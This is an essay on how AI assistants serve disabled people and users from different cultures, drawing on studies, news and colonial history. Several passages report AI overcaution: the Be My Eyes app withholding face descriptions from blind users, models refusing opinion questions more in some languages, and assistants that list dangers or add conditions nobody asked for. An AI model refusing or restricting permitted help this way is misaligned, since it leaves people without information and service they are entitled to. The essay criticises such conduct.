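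Supported decision-making means helping someone reach and carry out her own decision, instead of deciding for her. A supporter might read a tenancy agreement aloud in plain words, visit two flats with her, or tell a doctor what her gestures mean. Some of the methods are older than the convention. Shakespeare describes service brokers, whom British Columbia introduced in 1976 to help people with learning difficulties identify their needs and arrange support. He also describes "circles of support", in which friends, relatives and neighbours meet to help someone pursue her own plans. People with mental health problems can write crisis cards while they are well, listing whom to contact and which drugs to avoid.

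Governments and scholars disagree about whether Article 12 ever allows one person to decide for another. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention said that states must abolish substitute decision-making, including guardianship based on a person's best interests. The committee said that if serious efforts fail to establish what someone wants, others should act on their best interpretation of that person's will and preferences. Canada and Australia had ratified the convention earlier, declaring that they understood it to permit substitute decisions in some circumstances. In 2015 the psychologist Melvyn Freeman and colleagues argued in *The Lancet Psychiatry* that the committee's position could deprive people with severe mental illness of other rights, including the right to health.

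For someone unconscious after a crash, the two sides may do much the same thing, since a person who interprets her wishes is also choosing her treatment. They disagree more sharply about someone who is awake and objecting. If Daniel, in a manic episode, insists on putting his savings into a restaurant by tomorrow, his present wishes conflict with what he has wanted for years. Article 12 requires others to respect his will and preferences but doesn't specify what to do when the two conflict. The psychiatrist George Szmukler has proposed treating "will" as a person's settled commitments and "preferences" as what he wants at the moment, with the will normally taking priority. This might protect Daniel's savings, but it could also hold someone to old commitments after he has changed his mind. The same danger arises when an AI assistant remembers a user's old goals.

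Even those who defend substitute decisions usually want a court or another accountable body to authorise them, for a limited time and with a right of appeal. An AI assistant has no such authority, so neither side of this dispute gives much support for letting it quietly decide what a disabled adult may attempt.

### Describing faces to blind people

Be My Eyes is an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, who describe what the phone's camera shows. In 2023 it began testing an AI version built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Jonathan Mosen, a blind tester in New Zealand, used it to tell the bottles in a hotel bathroom apart and to learn what was in pictures. Then the app stopped describing people's faces, with a message that they had been obscured for privacy. Mosen felt he should have the same access to information as a sighted person, *The New York Times* reported that July.

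OpenAI's model could recognise some public figures, and the company worried about identifying people without their consent, which some places restrict by law. It also worried about what the model might say about a person's gender or emotional state. These reasons mainly protect the company and the people in the photographs rather than the user, so the restriction wasn't a protective refusal. Yet a sighted person can see whether her sister is smiling in a wedding photograph without asking a company. The rule applied to everyone, but it withheld information only from people who couldn't see the picture, much as a flight of steps keeps out only people who can't climb it.

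The users' objections had some effect. In a report on the model's safety that September, OpenAI said that testers wanted to know what they and the people they met looked like. It said it was designing ways for the app to describe faces without naming anyone, to give blind users a fairer experience. The app later went back to describing people's features. This fits Morris's argument that equal access often requires different treatment. It also shows that OpenAI had confused describing a face with identifying a person, when the app could describe someone's smile without identifying them.

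Whether a tool should name people is harder to resolve. A blind man at a party would like to know that his neighbour has just walked in, as the sighted guests do. But a tool that names strangers would be very useful to a stalker, and sighted people can't normally learn a stranger's name by looking at him either. An app that recognised only people who had agreed to it would give the blind man much of what he wants, but it would not identify a celebrity or local politician whom sighted guests would recognise without permission.

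Accuracy also matters more when the user can't check the answer. Be My Eyes warned testers not to rely on the AI for reading prescriptions, checking ingredients for allergens or crossing the street. Warning users this way respects their judgment if it gives them information they need about the tool. They can then use it to read a shampoo bottle but choose to ask a volunteer about their tablets. If the AI refused to read any label, they would avoid some mistakes but have less information than a flawed description would give them.

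### Who notices condescension?

Non-disabled developers may have trouble spotting what is wrong with an answer about disability. In a 2023 study by Vinitha Gadiraju and colleagues, 56 disabled people in 19 focus groups questioned a chatbot about disability and marked up its replies. They more often recognised subtle stereotypes they had met in their own lives, such as the disabled person who exists to inspire others or the able-bodied saviour, than anything blatantly offensive, which they rarely reported. A filter that looks for insults would miss most of these stereotypes. The chatbot is now old, but polite condescension is probably still hard to detect.

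Models also have trouble recognising ableism, meaning prejudice against disabled people, in what others write. For *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2025), Mahika Phutane, Ananya Seelam and Aditya Vashistha asked AI models and 190 human participants to rate and explain the harm in 200 social media comments directed at disabled people. The models rated the comments as less toxic than disabled participants did. Participants who read the models' explanations found that they contained wrong assumptions and sounded judgmental instead of educational, so a model can talk down to disabled people even when it correctly identifies ableism.

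In *Disability Across Cultures*, another 2025 study, Phutane and Vashistha asked 175 disabled people in the United States and India to judge such comments, and gave the same task to four American and four Indian models. The American models tended to overestimate how ableist the comments were, while the Indian models underestimated it. All eight were more tolerant of ableism in Hindi. Indian participants paid more attention than American participants to the speaker's intention and relationship to the disabled person, and often wanted to educate the speaker. The American models' overestimates do not necessarily contradict the earlier study, which found underestimates of general toxicity, a different measure, and did not compare countries.

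These results support asking disabled people to judge a model's answers. They also show that a developer can't treat one group's judgments as those of all disabled people. Neither of the 2025 studies tested whether disabled people's ratings would lead to better help with an actual task.

### Advice to behave like everyone else

Many autistic people use assistants to interpret a vague message from a manager or to soften an email. This help can rest on the assumption that the autistic person is the one who has misunderstood. The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued in 2012 that the difficulty is mutual, because non-autistic people are also bad at understanding autistic people. He called this the "double empathy problem". If he is right, an assistant that always rewrites the autistic person's message addresses only one side of the problem.

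Buse Carik and colleagues analysed discussions in 61 Reddit communities for neurodivergent people, a group that includes autistic people and people with ADHD. They reported in 2025 that users found assistants helpful for emotional support, communication, learning and work, but complained that some replies were too "neurotypical", meaning written as if for someone with a typical mind. People shared prompts that produced better answers. These prompts gave them some control over the help, but they had to do extra work to get what other users received without asking.

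In an experiment published in 2024, JiWoong Jang and colleagues asked 11 autistic adults to bring social difficulties from their own workplaces to a chatbot based on GPT-4 and to a person disguised as another chatbot. The participants strongly preferred the AI, but a coach who specialised in helping autistic people find work thought it gave them questionable advice.

Independent living writers would say that users know best what help they want. That is right about the style of the advice, and it deserves weight on the goal too. Someone who needs her wages may choose to write the cheerful email her manager expects, and an assistant that lectured her about being authentic would be imposing its own standard. But a coach may know more than she does about whether an email will annoy the manager, which is partly a matter of fact, and eleven people's preferences can't show that the advice worked.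 The assistant could offer her a direct draft and a conventional one, and explain how a typical manager might read each, so that she knows conforming is a choice.

### How an assistant differs from a human helper

The independent living movement asks a helper to take direction about how to help as well as what to do. An AI assistant suits this in some ways because it doesn't get tired or offended. A user can ask it to reword the same letter eight times without wondering whether she is being too demanding, as people who rely on human carers often do. But Hershey recruited her attendants, taught them her methods and could dismiss them. An assistant is already trained before the user starts working with it, much like the certified nursing assistants that Colorado's rule required. The user can give it instructions, but its developer's rules may override them, and the developer can replace the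 model overnight. She can switch to another company's assistant, though it may behave the same way.

Oliver's rewritten survey suggests that an assistant should first look for obstacles outside the person. Suppose a man says he can't cope with a 30-page benefits form. The assistant could offer him tips for improving his concentration, which treats him as the problem. It could also take him through the form one question at a time, and draft a request for the office to accept his answers by telephone. He may want the tips as well, but the assistant should offer the other options without waiting for him to ask, since he may not know they exist.

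When someone takes a risk, an assistant can't ride the bus with them, as Perske's supporters could. Suppose Ruth, who uses a wheelchair, asks for help planning a journey alone on a night train. A human companion could lift the chair if a ramp failed. The assistant can only tell her which stations have staff at midnight, how to book the ramp, who to ring if nobody comes and where she could sleep if she missed her connection. It should also say that some of this information may be out of date. If it mostly lists dangers and suggests that she bring a friend, she may well go anyway, without the little support it could have given. She also shouldn't get a worse plan for having mentioned the wheelchair, as Daniel might for mentioning his diagnosis.

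Supporting a decision requires more than letting the user make the final choice. An assistant can explain a tenancy agreement in plain language at any hour, which an overworked support worker may not be able to do. But simplifying a document means choosing what to leave out, and the user may need the summary because she can't read the original. A friend in a circle of support has known her for years, and other members can notice if he pushes her towards what suits him. An assistant usually talks to her alone, and its developer may profit if she comes to depend on it. That is close to the conflict of interest that Article 12 requires states to guard against. If she has people she trusts, the assistant could help her list questions to take to them. It shouldn't make consulting them a condition of its help, because avoiding dependence on relatives was much of what the movement wanted.

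Cheap AI assistance may also tempt whoever pays for care to cut human help. A council could give someone a talking tablet and reduce the hours of the person who gets her out of bed, although the tablet can't lift her. Under Morris's distinction between means and ends, the tablet serves her rights if it lets her run her own affairs and she keeps the hours of help she needs. It fails Morris's test if she ends up at home all day with the tablet for company, even if she enjoys talking to it.

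AI assistance needs the most caution when people can't type or speak their instructions. Some of them communicate through devices that turn symbols or eye movements into speech. In a 2023 study by Stephanie Valencia and colleagues, 12 users of such devices tried tools that expanded a few words into full sentences. They valued the time and effort this could save, but they wanted the sentences to sound like them. A user can reject a wrong sentence if she can read it and has a way to say no. Otherwise, people could mistake the tool's words for hers. People made a similar mistake in the 1990s with facilitated communication, in which a helper steadied a disabled person's hand over a keyboard. Parents read long, moving messages from children they had thought couldn't communicate. Controlled tests then showed that the helpers had been writing the messages, usually without realising it.

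An assistant could make the opposite mistake about the young man whom Morris visited. If his school had asked it to summarise his file and recommend a care plan, it would have read years of notes from teachers and carers who all agreed that he couldn't say yes or no, and it would probably have repeated this confidently. To find out that he could, somebody had to sit with him and notice where he was looking.

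## Whose standards do an assistant's defaults carry?

An assistant that summarised the young man's file would repeat the assumptions of people who at least knew him. When a user says little about herself, an assistant relies on assumptions it picked up in training, and some groups contributed far more to that training than others. The assistant applied one of these assumptions to the woman in Lagos who wanted a letter declining a job in Toronto. It offered to help her talk to her parents about boundaries, although she hadn't mentioned any trouble with them.

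Setting boundaries can be excellent advice for someone whose mother rings her at work six times a day. The advice imposes a standard, and is parochial in that sense, when an assistant assumes that every adult needs it.

### How the advice about boundaries gets in

A language model first learns from huge amounts of text. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* cites an analysis of more than 1,800 datasets, most of which came from Europe and North America. African and South American creators accounted for fewer than 0.2% of them. Jeripity Venkata, who audited assistants' advice on family dilemmas, suspects that the kind of text matters too, because self-help books, relationship forums and therapy transcripts are heavily individualist. When a family settles a dilemma by asking an uncle over dinner, the conversation produces no text for a model to learn from.

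More varied training text may not be enough to change this. Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025), in *Ontologies in Design*, probed four older chatbots and concluded that other ways of seeing the world mostly did not appear in the output, even when the training data contained them. They mention therapy applications, where the idea of healing as a community may never come up.

The developer then trains the model on example conversations, and this step may matter most. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved copies of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models during this training and tracked their stances on topics such as immigration. Training one small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of the training. Training the same model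 on a different set of examples made it more favourable to immigration instead. WildChat's replies came from GPT-3.5, so the new model was picking up an older assistant's tendencies. A company that reuses old replies as examples could pass on a tendency to favour boundaries without anyone deciding to.

Next, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers like the ones they chose. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these ratings inevitably carry the raters' cultural backgrounds. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that models tuned on human feedback skewed towards the opinions of liberal, well-paid and well-educated Americans. But Bhatia and colleagues found that this stage rarely changed the stances the examples had set, because the preferred and rejected answers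 in standard datasets express nearly the same values. If both answers tell a daughter to set boundaries, a rater can pick the better-written one but can't reject that advice. When the researchers made pairs that differed in values, the training could change a model's stance.

Developers often compare answers using a reward model, a program that predicts which answer people would prefer. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) tests whether these programs detect cultural mistakes. One deliberately altered answer describes distance and autonomy between generations as a cornerstone of Chinese society, and a culturally aware reward model should give it a lower score. A reward model that doesn't penalize that answer is unlikely to penalize the same assumption in advice to a Chinese user. The test has a weakness, though, because many Chinese adults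 do want some distance from their parents.

Written rules may also contribute. Anthropic's constitution refers to users' autonomy, and Jeripity Venkata suggests that such principles help explain Claude's slant. But GPT-5.4's advice in the audit was just as individualist as Claude's, so Anthropic's rules are unlikely to be the main cause. People also have to interpret rules and training goals. Anthropic reports that after training on relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was half as sycophantic in that area as Opus 4.6. To measure this, somebody had to decide which replies counted as flattery. If a daughter says her duty is to stay and the model agrees, a marker who thinks adults should put themselves first might count that as flattery.

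Developers can correct only the biases they test for. If they test only in English, they know little about what the model tells people who use other languages.

The norm appears in real conversations. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) analysed 308,210 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025. "Healthy boundaries" was among the values most over-represented in its relationship advice compared with its other conversations. This doesn't mean most of the advice mentioned boundaries, and the category wasn't limited to parents. "Filial piety" also appeared, among thousands of rarer values. None of these studies traced the norm from text to advice in a single assistant, so the route is plausible but unproven.

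### What survey answers show

Many researchers give models the same questions that social scientists ask people. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, ten questions on matters such as religion, abortion and trust. They placed the answers on a map of 107 countries and territories. One axis runs from a concern with economic and physical security to "self-expression", which includes tolerance of diversity and support for gender equality. The other runs from traditional to secular values. All five models were near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

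Those models are now outdated, but the general result has held. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several Chinese ones. The ten that answered enough questions all fell in the self-expressive half of the map, so the lean isn't peculiar to OpenAI or to American companies. "Western" describes it only loosely, though, since two small Qwen models gave such secular answers that their positions were above the top edge of the plotted map.

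Writing in another language doesn't bring a model's opinions much closer to local ones. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 survey questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B in seven languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' English answers were 0.31 to 0.36 away from those of people interviewed in each language. Asking in that language changed the models' answers, but it brought Gemini's closer by just 0.012 and took the other three models' slightly further away.

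*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found instead that models' answers for every country clustered near the middle of the scale. Such an average is not clearly a Western standard, but it is still a single standard for everyone. All of these results concern parochialism in the sense of imposed standards, and they give no reason to think that a model serves Finns better than Jordanians.

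### Are the surveys measuring anything?

A person who says that religion matters a great deal will probably say so again if the interviewer reads the options in reverse order, but a model is more likely to change its answer. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) made changes of this kind to 180 survey questions and gave them to five leading models of the time. The answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries. The researchers also re-examined a claim that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. When they let the model answer that it had no preference, it always did.

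Nguyen and Ahmad report a similar problem. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries. They also found that a model's inconsistency on a question was larger than the spread between models in 49 of 117 cases.

This is a good reason to distrust claims that one assistant is Finnish and another is Dutch. It is weaker evidence against a lean that the models share, because that comparison concerns the differences between them. The friendly and combative instructions also tended to push the models further towards self-expressive and secular answers, so the neutral wording didn't create the lean. Khan and colleagues say that their work doesn't make such evaluations fundamentally invalid. For models up to early 2026, the shared direction seems fairly safe to believe, but the exact positions don't.

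Tao and colleagues warn against assuming that survey answers predict everyday behaviour, so studies of actual advice matter more here. Even if a model always gave the same survey answer about abortion, we wouldn't know what advice it would give a daughter with a job offer abroad.

### Advice about family, marriage and work

*CCD-Bench* (2025) comes a little closer to advice by having models choose among legitimate answers that reflect different cultures. The models favoured the Nordic and Germanic answers, and usually justified their choice by citing planning for the future and improving performance. The test was only in English.

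Jeripity Venkata audited advice that assistants wrote themselves. On a scale from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), the replies averaged 0.76 points above the local survey answers. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.46 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It was 1.85 for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. Japan was the exception at −0.43, so the assistants treated Japanese users as more group-minded than Japanese people say they are. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to an outdated stereotype.

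The sizes of these gaps may be unreliable because a model's rating of a piece of advice and a nation's average view of divorce are different things, even when both are converted to a five-point scale. Nigeria's average on divorce is also given as exactly 1, which is possible for a real average only if everyone gave the same extreme answer. That figure contributes to the largest national gap.

The scores for the advice alone are easier to trust. Nigerians and Americans who asked in English without naming their country sent identical messages, and the replies scored 4.17 and 4.23 respectively. When the Nigerian messages included the sentence "I am from Nigeria", the average fell to about 3.8. So the woman in Lagos would get the same advice as an American unless she said where she lives.

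Even that advice wasn't typically American. The American users' replies scored 4.23, against a national survey score of about 3.5, and Germany's gap of 0.68 was not far below India's. The standard may reflect Western advice columnists, or the well-educated Americans in the 2023 finding about human feedback, more than the West as a whole. A factory worker in Ohio who expects to look after his mother could find it just as foreign.

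The language of a conversation can also change how a model assesses someone's needs. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* describes an experiment in which models received the same information about a friend's depression in English and in Chinese. In English, they rated the depression as more severe and were more likely to recommend a therapist. Matching local habits doesn't make either reply right, because the right reply depends on how ill the friend is.

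According to The Decoder, Anthropic researchers analysed 309,815 conversations from two weeks in May 2026 and also found that the values Claude expressed varied with the language and the model. The Week's *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* reports that Claude was warmer and more polite in Arabic. This evidence comes from real users, but a Claude model labelled the values, and the study's four main dimensions captured only about 15% of the variation left after allowing for the task, the topic and the user's own values. A warmer tone also needn't mean different advice, since an assistant could use courteous Arabic and still tell an Egyptian daughter to set boundaries.

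### Writing that drifts towards American habits

For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. Just over half of them saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The first food it suggested to Indian writers was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

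Indian and American pieces were more alike when both groups had suggestions. Their average similarity was 0.54 with suggestions and 0.48 without, where 1 is the maximum. Suggestions moved Indian writing 0.22 standard deviations closer to unaided American writing, but moved American writing only 0.12 closer to unaided Indian writing. A program trained to guess each writer's country was right 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. On the leave emails alone, which contain no festivals or dishes that could reveal the writer's country, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, though it had few emails to learn from.

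Most Indian writers ignored the suggestion of pizza and wrote about what they liked, but they often described it differently. One unaided writer explained that at Diwali the family worships the goddess Lakshmi, lights earthen lamps and honours cows. Another, who accepted suggestions, wrote accurately about lights, sweets, family gatherings and "happiness and warmth", but much of this could also describe Christmas.

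This is good evidence of an imposed standard, and it shows that suggestions can impose one even when people are free to refuse them. The evidence of partiality is weaker than the paper's summary implies. Suggestions cut the Indians' writing time by 35% and the Americans' by 30%, with no reliable difference, although Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Americans benefited more. The Indians did get less out of each suggestion they accepted, and had to accept more of them. The experiment also used an old model, GPT-4o, so it needs repeating before anyone applies its figures to current writing tools.

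### Refusals and unequal service

A model's refusals can also reflect somebody's standards about which topics are too sensitive to discuss. In Nguyen and Ahmad's tests, Llama 3.1 8B would not say whether homosexuality or abortion can be justified, however they worded the instructions. AceGPT 7B, a model built for Arabic, declined to answer a question about national pride. When Wedgwood and colleagues varied only the language, they got usable answers to about 85% of their questions from Gemini 2.5 Flash and to almost all of them from GPT-5.4. They attribute Gemini's lower figure to high refusal rates in certain languages.

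This is weak evidence about whether assistants withhold help. Declining to give an opinion on abortion is different from refusing to tell a frightened 19-year-old where she can get medical advice, and the assistants in Jeripity Venkata's study refused none of the family dilemmas in any language. A better test would ask the same practical questions about sex, religion and politics in many languages and count how many go unanswered in each. The reasons for the refusals would also matter. A model might refuse because the people who trained it think the subject shameful, in which case it would be imposing their standard on users. If it refuses only because its safety filter misreads Swahili, the problem is worse service for Swahili speakers.

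Worse service of that kind is parochialism as partiality, even if nobody at the company feels special attachment to English speakers. A developer is close, in a practical sense, to people whose writing fills its datasets and whose complaints its staff can read. *Implicit bias in digital health* reports that models reproduce the health attitudes of internet users more accurately than those of people who are offline, and do better with richer and more educated groups. It attributes this to data about these groups being easier to get. A model could reproduce these groups' attitudes most accurately without sharing any of their values.

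Unequal service and imposed standards need separate remedies. A company could spend heavily until its assistant wrote beautiful Hausa, and the assistant might still give Hausa speakers the same talk about boundaries. It could also treat family duty with great respect but get the dose of a child's medicine wrong in Hausa.

### Should some standards be universal?

Wedgwood and colleagues are careful not to assume that advice should match local opinion, although comparing the two can suggest that it should. The dilemmas with the largest and smallest gaps in Jeripity Venkata's audit show why this caution is needed.

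| Dilemma | Gap from local survey answers | What the user says |
|---|---|---|
| A wife's career | +1.85 | Her husband and both families want her to stop working, and she doesn't want to |
| An arranged marriage | +1.78 | The family has begun making plans, but the user feels no emotional connection |
| An unhappy marriage | +1.44 | The warmth has gone, but both families oppose divorce |
| A religious event or a work event | −0.04 | The two fall on the same days |
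| A manager's mistake | −0.26 | Objecting openly could damage the user's career |

The wife has already said what she wants. An assistant that followed the national average would side with her husband, which is the opposite of the responsiveness Tronto asks of carers. So the largest gap in the audit is poor evidence of an imposed standard. The case of the eldest child with an offer abroad is better evidence, because that user describes a conflict without saying which way they lean.

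Domestic violence further strengthens the objection to local standards. Suppose a woman tells an assistant that her husband hits her and that her relatives call it a private matter. Even if most people in her district agreed with them, the assistant should not tell her to put up with it. She is the one getting hurt, and a survey measures what other people think she should bear. Some of her neighbours will also think the violence is wrong, so condemning it doesn't mean siding with foreigners against her whole community.

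An assistant's advice contains more standards than this argument can justify applying to everyone. Nobody should have to endure violence or marry against their will. But telling an adult to keep her parents at a distance mostly ranks one decent way of living above another. Arranged marriage involves both kinds of standard. An assistant should find out whether the family would accept a refusal, wherever the user lives. It has much less reason to insist that a couple feel a strong connection before they commit, since many people expect affection to come later.

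A universal standard doesn't settle what a woman with a violent husband needs tonight. An assistant that tells her to ring the police and go to a shelter assumes that the police will come, a shelter has room, and she can pay for the journey. If none of that is true where she lives, the safest place may be her aunt's house.

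## How did care justify colonial rule, and does the comparison fit AI?

Colonial governments also claimed to know what women in other countries needed. They tried to change how colonised women dressed and conducted their sexual and family lives, and said this was for the women's own moral good. Narayan (1995) calls such justifications "colonial care discourse" in *Colonialism and Its Others*, an article that theorists of care and empire still argue about.

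### Ruling as an obligation

By 1914 European states held roughly 85% of the earth as colonies, protectorates and other possessions. Narayan asks how most people in those European states brought themselves to support this, and even see it as a duty. She doesn't deny that colonisers wanted money, but people seem rarely to have defended colonial rule or slavery on grounds of crude self-interest alone.

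Colonisers defended their rule as a service to the people they ruled. Racist stereotypes supported this defence by portraying colonised people as inferior, and so not entitled to the rights Europeans claimed for themselves, and as childlike, and so in need of guidance. Forced religious conversion could then be presented as concern for their souls. Putting them to work in a colonial economy supposedly gave them technology, education and good habits. The phrase "the white man's burden" expressed both an obligation to civilise others and a feeling of being weighed down by it.

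Narayan thinks rulers talked like this mainly to make domination "morally palatable" to those who took part in it, rather than to win over the people they ruled. A short article can't prove such a claim about the motives of millions of people. Missionaries, for example, also had a practical reason to describe their work as kindness, because they needed donations. But her suggestion explains how such talk could flourish in London even if few people in the colonies believed it.

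Care theorists often criticize liberal philosophers for imagining people as independent individuals who deal with one another as equals. Narayan replies that most of these philosophers also endorsed colonialism and thought they had fatherly duties towards supposed inferiors. She quotes John Stuart Mill, who described the West Indies as the place where England "finds it convenient to carry on the production of sugar". Mill credited English capital for this production and did not mention the people who cut the cane.

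It isn't enough to remind everyone that people depend on one another. Colonisers and colonised both knew they were connected, but they gave very different accounts of the connection and whether it was just.

### Protection in New South Wales

In 1909, for example, the Australian state of New South Wales gave its Aborigines Protection Board a legal duty of "general supervision and care" over all Aboriginal people, including protecting them from injustice and fraud. The board managed reserves and handed out blankets and rations. From 1915 it could also take children from their parents without first proving neglect in court, if it decided this would serve a child's moral or physical welfare. It sent many girls to a home at Cootamundra to be trained as domestic servants, then placed them with white employers.

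Jack Patten and Bill Ferguson, who led the Aborigines Progressive Association, published a pamphlet about the same policy in January 1938, as white Australians celebrated 150 years of British settlement. They asked readers whether their consciences were clear, and wrote that protection was killing Aboriginal people as surely as the early settlers' guns and poisoned bread had. They told readers, "Above all, we do not ask for your 'protection'," and said they wanted full citizenship.

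The board's officers may well have believed their own account. A sincere officer could take a girl from her family, see that she had food and clothes, and never find out what her mother thought, because the law didn't require her mother's consent.

Narayan doubts that such an officer would have corrected himself by cultivating his sympathy or his reason. She thinks these demeaning pictures of other people usually give way when those people challenge them. Western women and colonised people, including Patten and Ferguson, insisted that they had the abilities that supposedly entitled white men to rights. They also redescribed their protection as force and exploitation.

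Sympathy still played some part. Narayan says that slave narratives drew attention to suffering and made it hard for readers to keep believing that slaves were happy. In New South Wales, a renamed board kept its powers over Aboriginal people until 1969, three decades after the pamphlet. Aboriginal campaigners for the 1967 change to Australia's constitution needed, and won, the votes of a mostly white electorate. Narayan seems right that resistance mattered more than spontaneous kindness, but resistance often worked by making other people pay attention.

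People who resist colonial rule can also impose their own ideas of what others are like. Some Indian nationalists treated women as guardians of tradition and spirituality, which honoured them but shut them out of much of political and working life. Narayan later wrote more about the habit of treating a culture as uniform.

### Neglected daughters

The philosopher Virginia Held argued that care can exist without justice, since some families manage with plenty of care and little justice. Narayan answers with an example from India, where the population had far fewer women than expected. Some families killed newborn girls or aborted female foetuses, but the main cause seemed to be that parents gave daughters less food and medical care than sons, apparently without intending to.

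Asking these parents to be more attentive might not help much if a daughter will cost them a dowry and then leave for her husband's household. Narayan argues that justice has to change what having a daughter means and costs, and she calls such justice an "enabling condition" for adequate care. Care can also enable justice, as when attention to the suffering of poor people in a rich country leads to a legal right to medical treatment. She doesn't claim that care and justice always support each other.

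The example complicates her account of colonialism because these girls suffer from too little care, while the board in New South Wales imposed too much control. A theory that warned only against interference would not help the girls.

### A right to refuse the relationship

Care theorists disagree about what Narayan's criticism means for their theory. According to Mooten's *Toward a Postcolonial Ethics of Care* (2015), Fiona Robinson, who extended care ethics to international relations, counted Narayan among writers "troubled by" or "hostile" to the theory. Mooten thinks Narayan was offering a conditional alliance. This reading seems better, since Narayan ends by suggesting that care and justice can be "collaborators and allies".

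Robinson had already extended care ethics beyond the home to global relations of power. She also connected its view of human dependence with non-Western ideas such as ubuntu, a southern African idea that people become persons through other people. Mooten thinks this is necessary but not enough. She wants care theorists to stop idealising relationships and to include inequality in their account of them. She is thinking partly of migrant nannies and maids, whose employers may depend on them heavily and still have most of the power.

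The geographers Pat Noxolo, Parvati Raghuram and Clare Madge have criticised the idea of responsibility itself, as Heier explains in *The relevance of critical insights of postcolonial theory*. The people who call for responsibility, and those they call on, usually seem to live in rich countries. The people they feel responsible for appear only as the poor subjects of someone else's concern. There are also no agreed standards for judging whether someone has met a responsibility, so any action may count as success.

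Care theorists tend to treat walking away from a relationship as abandonment. But colonisers forced the relationship on colonised people, who may want less of it. Noxolo, Raghuram and Madge therefore defend a politics of refusal. People might refuse to remain dependent, demand to be left alone, or decline to answer, which could make the other side listen better. Heier concludes that responsibility should mean being responsible *to do* something rather than *for* someone.

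This correction would have been useful in New South Wales, but it is harder to apply where the people who can refuse help aren't the ones who need it. If a health minister turns down a foreign programme for rural clinics, a sick farmer may never hear of the offer.

### How the comparison reached AI

In 2020, Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac applied this history to AI in *Decolonial AI*. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, so the criticism came partly from inside the industry. The article uses the idea of "coloniality", meaning patterns of power that outlast colonial rule, so its argument doesn't depend on showing that a conquest took place. It looks for these patterns in biased algorithms, badly paid data work, and product testing on people with weak legal protection. It also warns that "AI for good" projects in poorer countries can create dependence.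 As one remedy, it proposes "reverse tutelage", in which powerful institutions learn from people they usually expect to teach.

Birhane (2020) goes further and argues that traditional colonialism and "algorithmic colonialism" share a desire to dominate, but that companies now control digital infrastructure and don't need "brute physical force".

Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) makes a similar case, comparing OpenAI and its rivals to empires because they take other people's writing and art as training data, rely on cheap labour and justify themselves with a mission to benefit humanity. She reports that Kenyan workers, paid a few dollars an hour at most, read descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help build a filter for OpenAI. The filter was meant to protect users from such material, so the company cared for one group by exposing another to it. Hao acknowledges that AI companies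 don't use the open violence of the old empires.

Some scholars object to stretching the vocabulary of colonialism in this way. In *Decolonization Is Not a Metaphor* (2012), Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang warned against using "decolonisation" for all sorts of social improvements, because for them it means giving back land and Indigenous life. They weren't writing about AI, but their warning also applies to calling a software contract colonial.

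Narayan describes a way of talking that presents power over people as a service to them. A company could talk that way without being an empire, so her argument doesn't depend on whether AI companies resemble colonial powers.

### Who defines the need?

In January 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation committed $50 million in funding, technology and technical support to bring AI to primary health clinics in Africa. They hope to reach 1,000 clinics and the communities around them by 2028, beginning in Rwanda. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) says the tools can help health workers follow complex guidelines and spend less time on paperwork.

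The announcement opens by describing a growing gap between what AI can do and what people experience, and only then turns to Africa's shortage of about 5.6 million health workers. A company that sells AI will naturally notice places that have too little of it. OpenAI also writes that it knows people "want more agency over their health", but doesn't say who told it this.

But Rwanda's government had its own idea of what it needed. It wanted tools to support decisions by its more than 60,000 community health workers, according to Health Policy Watch's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (2026). About 70% of their cases are malaria. In Associated Press' *Rwanda to test AI-powered technology in clinics* (2026), Andrew Muhire, a senior health ministry official, called the programme a "transformative opportunity" and said it would strengthen clinical judgment, not replace it. This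 is very different from a board deciding what Aboriginal people needed.

Some Rwandans would define the need differently. Audace Niyonkuru, who runs the AI and open data company Digital Umuganda, told the Associated Press that tools that don't work in Kinyarwanda would be "a serious barrier to effective care". About 75% of Rwandans speak the language, and English is not widely spoken. His company may have a commercial interest in the answer, but he is plainly right that language matters when a nurse has to explain a treatment to a patient.

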